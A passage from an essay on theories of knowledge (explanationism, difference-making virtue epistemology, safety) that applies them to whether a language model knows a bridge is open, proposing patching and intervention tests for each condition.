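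Deduction also poses a problem for the theory. Suppose someone knows that a mouse is three feet from the foot of a four-foot flagpole with an owl on top, and works out that the mouse is five feet from the owl. Her premises seem to explain her belief, and the distance itself doesn't seem to help explain it. The example comes from Alan Goldman, not the Goldman who proposed the causal theory. Bogardus and Perrin reply that reasoning puts her in a position to see that the conclusion is true, much as putting a puzzle together lets her see the picture. *Consequences of Explanationism* (2025) discusses this reply and presents two cases of deductive knowledge as counterexamples to the claim that knowledge always meets the theory's condition.

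### Being right through ability

Virtue epistemologists compare knowing with succeeding through skill. A footballer who stumbles and knocks the ball into the net by accident has scored, but we don't credit the goal to her skill. These philosophers say a person knows something when she is right because of her own abilities, such as good eyesight or memory. John Greco took this to mean that the person's ability must be the most salient part of the explanation of why she is right. Jennifer Lackey objected that a visitor to Chicago can learn where the Sears Tower is by asking a passer-by, even though the passer-by's knowledge of the city is the most salient part of the explanation.

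Difference-making virtue epistemology replaces salience with a comparison. A person's ability must produce her belief, and this must make a difference to whether she is right. Steven Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon who pecks only at red things, illustrates what counts as making a difference. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet triangle, its being red makes the difference. "Colored" is too broad, since she would have ignored a green triangle, and "scarlet" is too narrow, since she would have pecked at a crimson one. For knowledge, the main requirement is that whenever the person's ability produces a belief about the question in a relevantly similar situation, that belief is true.

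This is close to safety, but "relevantly similar" means normal instead of nearby. A situation can be normal because things usually happen that way, or because a rule or social practice calls for it. The visitor to Chicago knows if passers-by there normally give honest and competent directions. Someone who mistakes a dog for a sheep, while a real sheep stands out of sight, doesn't know that there is a sheep in the field, because it is normal for a field to contain a dog and no sheep. The theory also answers Greco's question about Lottie and the caller. A winning ticket is a normal possibility, however rare, because winning is part of the point of a lottery, but bad advice is not a normal possibility for a support line, because it is not part of the point of one.

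Bogardus and Perrin criticize a related theory by Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese, on which a belief must be true in all situations at least as normal as the actual one. They object that it excludes too much knowledge, because people sometimes misremember their breakfast in normal conditions, and a student can know some answers in an exam and get others wrong. If the theory required truth in only many normal situations, it would count too much as knowledge. Suppose someone unexpectedly puts drops in your eyes that blur your vision, and you guess the letters on an eye chart correctly. You don't know what the letters are, even though in most normal situations you have no drops in your eyes and read the chart easily. Difference-making virtue epistemology also requires the belief to be true in every normal situation, so it faces the same choice between requiring truth in all of them or only in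 many.

The theory also has trouble with the copied report. If the operator's office requires him to look at the barriers and he nearly always does, a copied report is abnormal. If we set copied reports aside, the model is right in every normal situation and seems to know, even on the morning when the report was copied. To avoid this, we have to hold the copying fixed and ask whether the bridge could normally have been closed. Likewise, in the sheep example, we have to hold the dog fixed and vary the sheep. But the theory has no general rule for which unusual features to hold fixed.

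### Testing a model against each condition

A researcher could test the bridge model against each of these conditions. The last column of the table gives the result that would count against the model knowing that the bridge is open.

| Condition | Test | Result against knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lucky causation | Freeze backups and change the bridge's status, then repeat in small variations of the morning | No effect on this morning's answer, or a closed bridge causes "open" in most variations |
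| Safety | Run the same variations and compare each answer with the barriers | The model could easily have answered "open" in the same way with the bridge closed |
| Sartorio's principle | Remove the state and record which other parts change | The removal itself activates a part that produces "open" |
| Explanationism | Change the bridge, then trace the report back to its source | The report would have read "open" anyway, with nothing in its history due to the open bridge |
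| Difference-making virtue epistemology | Run the model on reports from normal mornings | The same mechanism gives a false answer on one of them |

Safety concerns only beliefs formed in the same way. It is hard to say what "the same way" means for a person, as Nozick found with the grandmother, but patching gives the phrase a fairly definite meaning for a model. Suppose we create 100 variations of this morning, and the model answers "open" in 90 of them. The bridge is closed in 12 of the 90, so 13.3% of these answers are false. We then freeze the backups and patch the status state in each run. The patch changes the answer in 60 of the 90 runs, and only three of those 60 original answers (5%) are false. In the other 30 runs the answer depended on the weekday, and nine of the original answers are false. If this morning's answer came through the status state, 5% is the relevant figure. We still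 have to decide how finely to describe the state, so the problem of methods remains.

To apply Sartorio's principle to the small bridge network, a researcher who removes r has to check b as well as the answer. Under preemption, removing r turns b on, so r's absence causes the answer and r fails the condition. Under overdetermination, b stays as it was, so r's absence contributes nothing and r passes. Freezing b at its actual value would hide this difference, because r's absence could then have no effect through b in the preemption case.

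In a guardian angel case, the facts are made to match the belief, so a researcher has to test which one depends on the other. Suppose the model posts online whether a bridge is open, and a crew raises or lowers the barriers to match, so the answers and the barriers always agree. Patching the model's state changes its answer and, a few minutes later, the barriers. To test the dependence, the researcher has to lower the barriers herself, keep the crew away, and run the model again. If it still answers "open", its answer did not depend on the barriers, and the earlier agreement came from the crew.

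Changing the barriers also distinguishes two errors that reliably cancel out from two that cancel by luck. Suppose the operator's keyboard swaps "open" and "closed", and the model has learned from earlier reports to swap them back. If the answer is correct each time the researcher raises or lowers the barriers, explanationism counts it as knowledge. If the keyboard instead picks one of the two words at random, the answer will soon be wrong as the researcher keeps changing the barriers.
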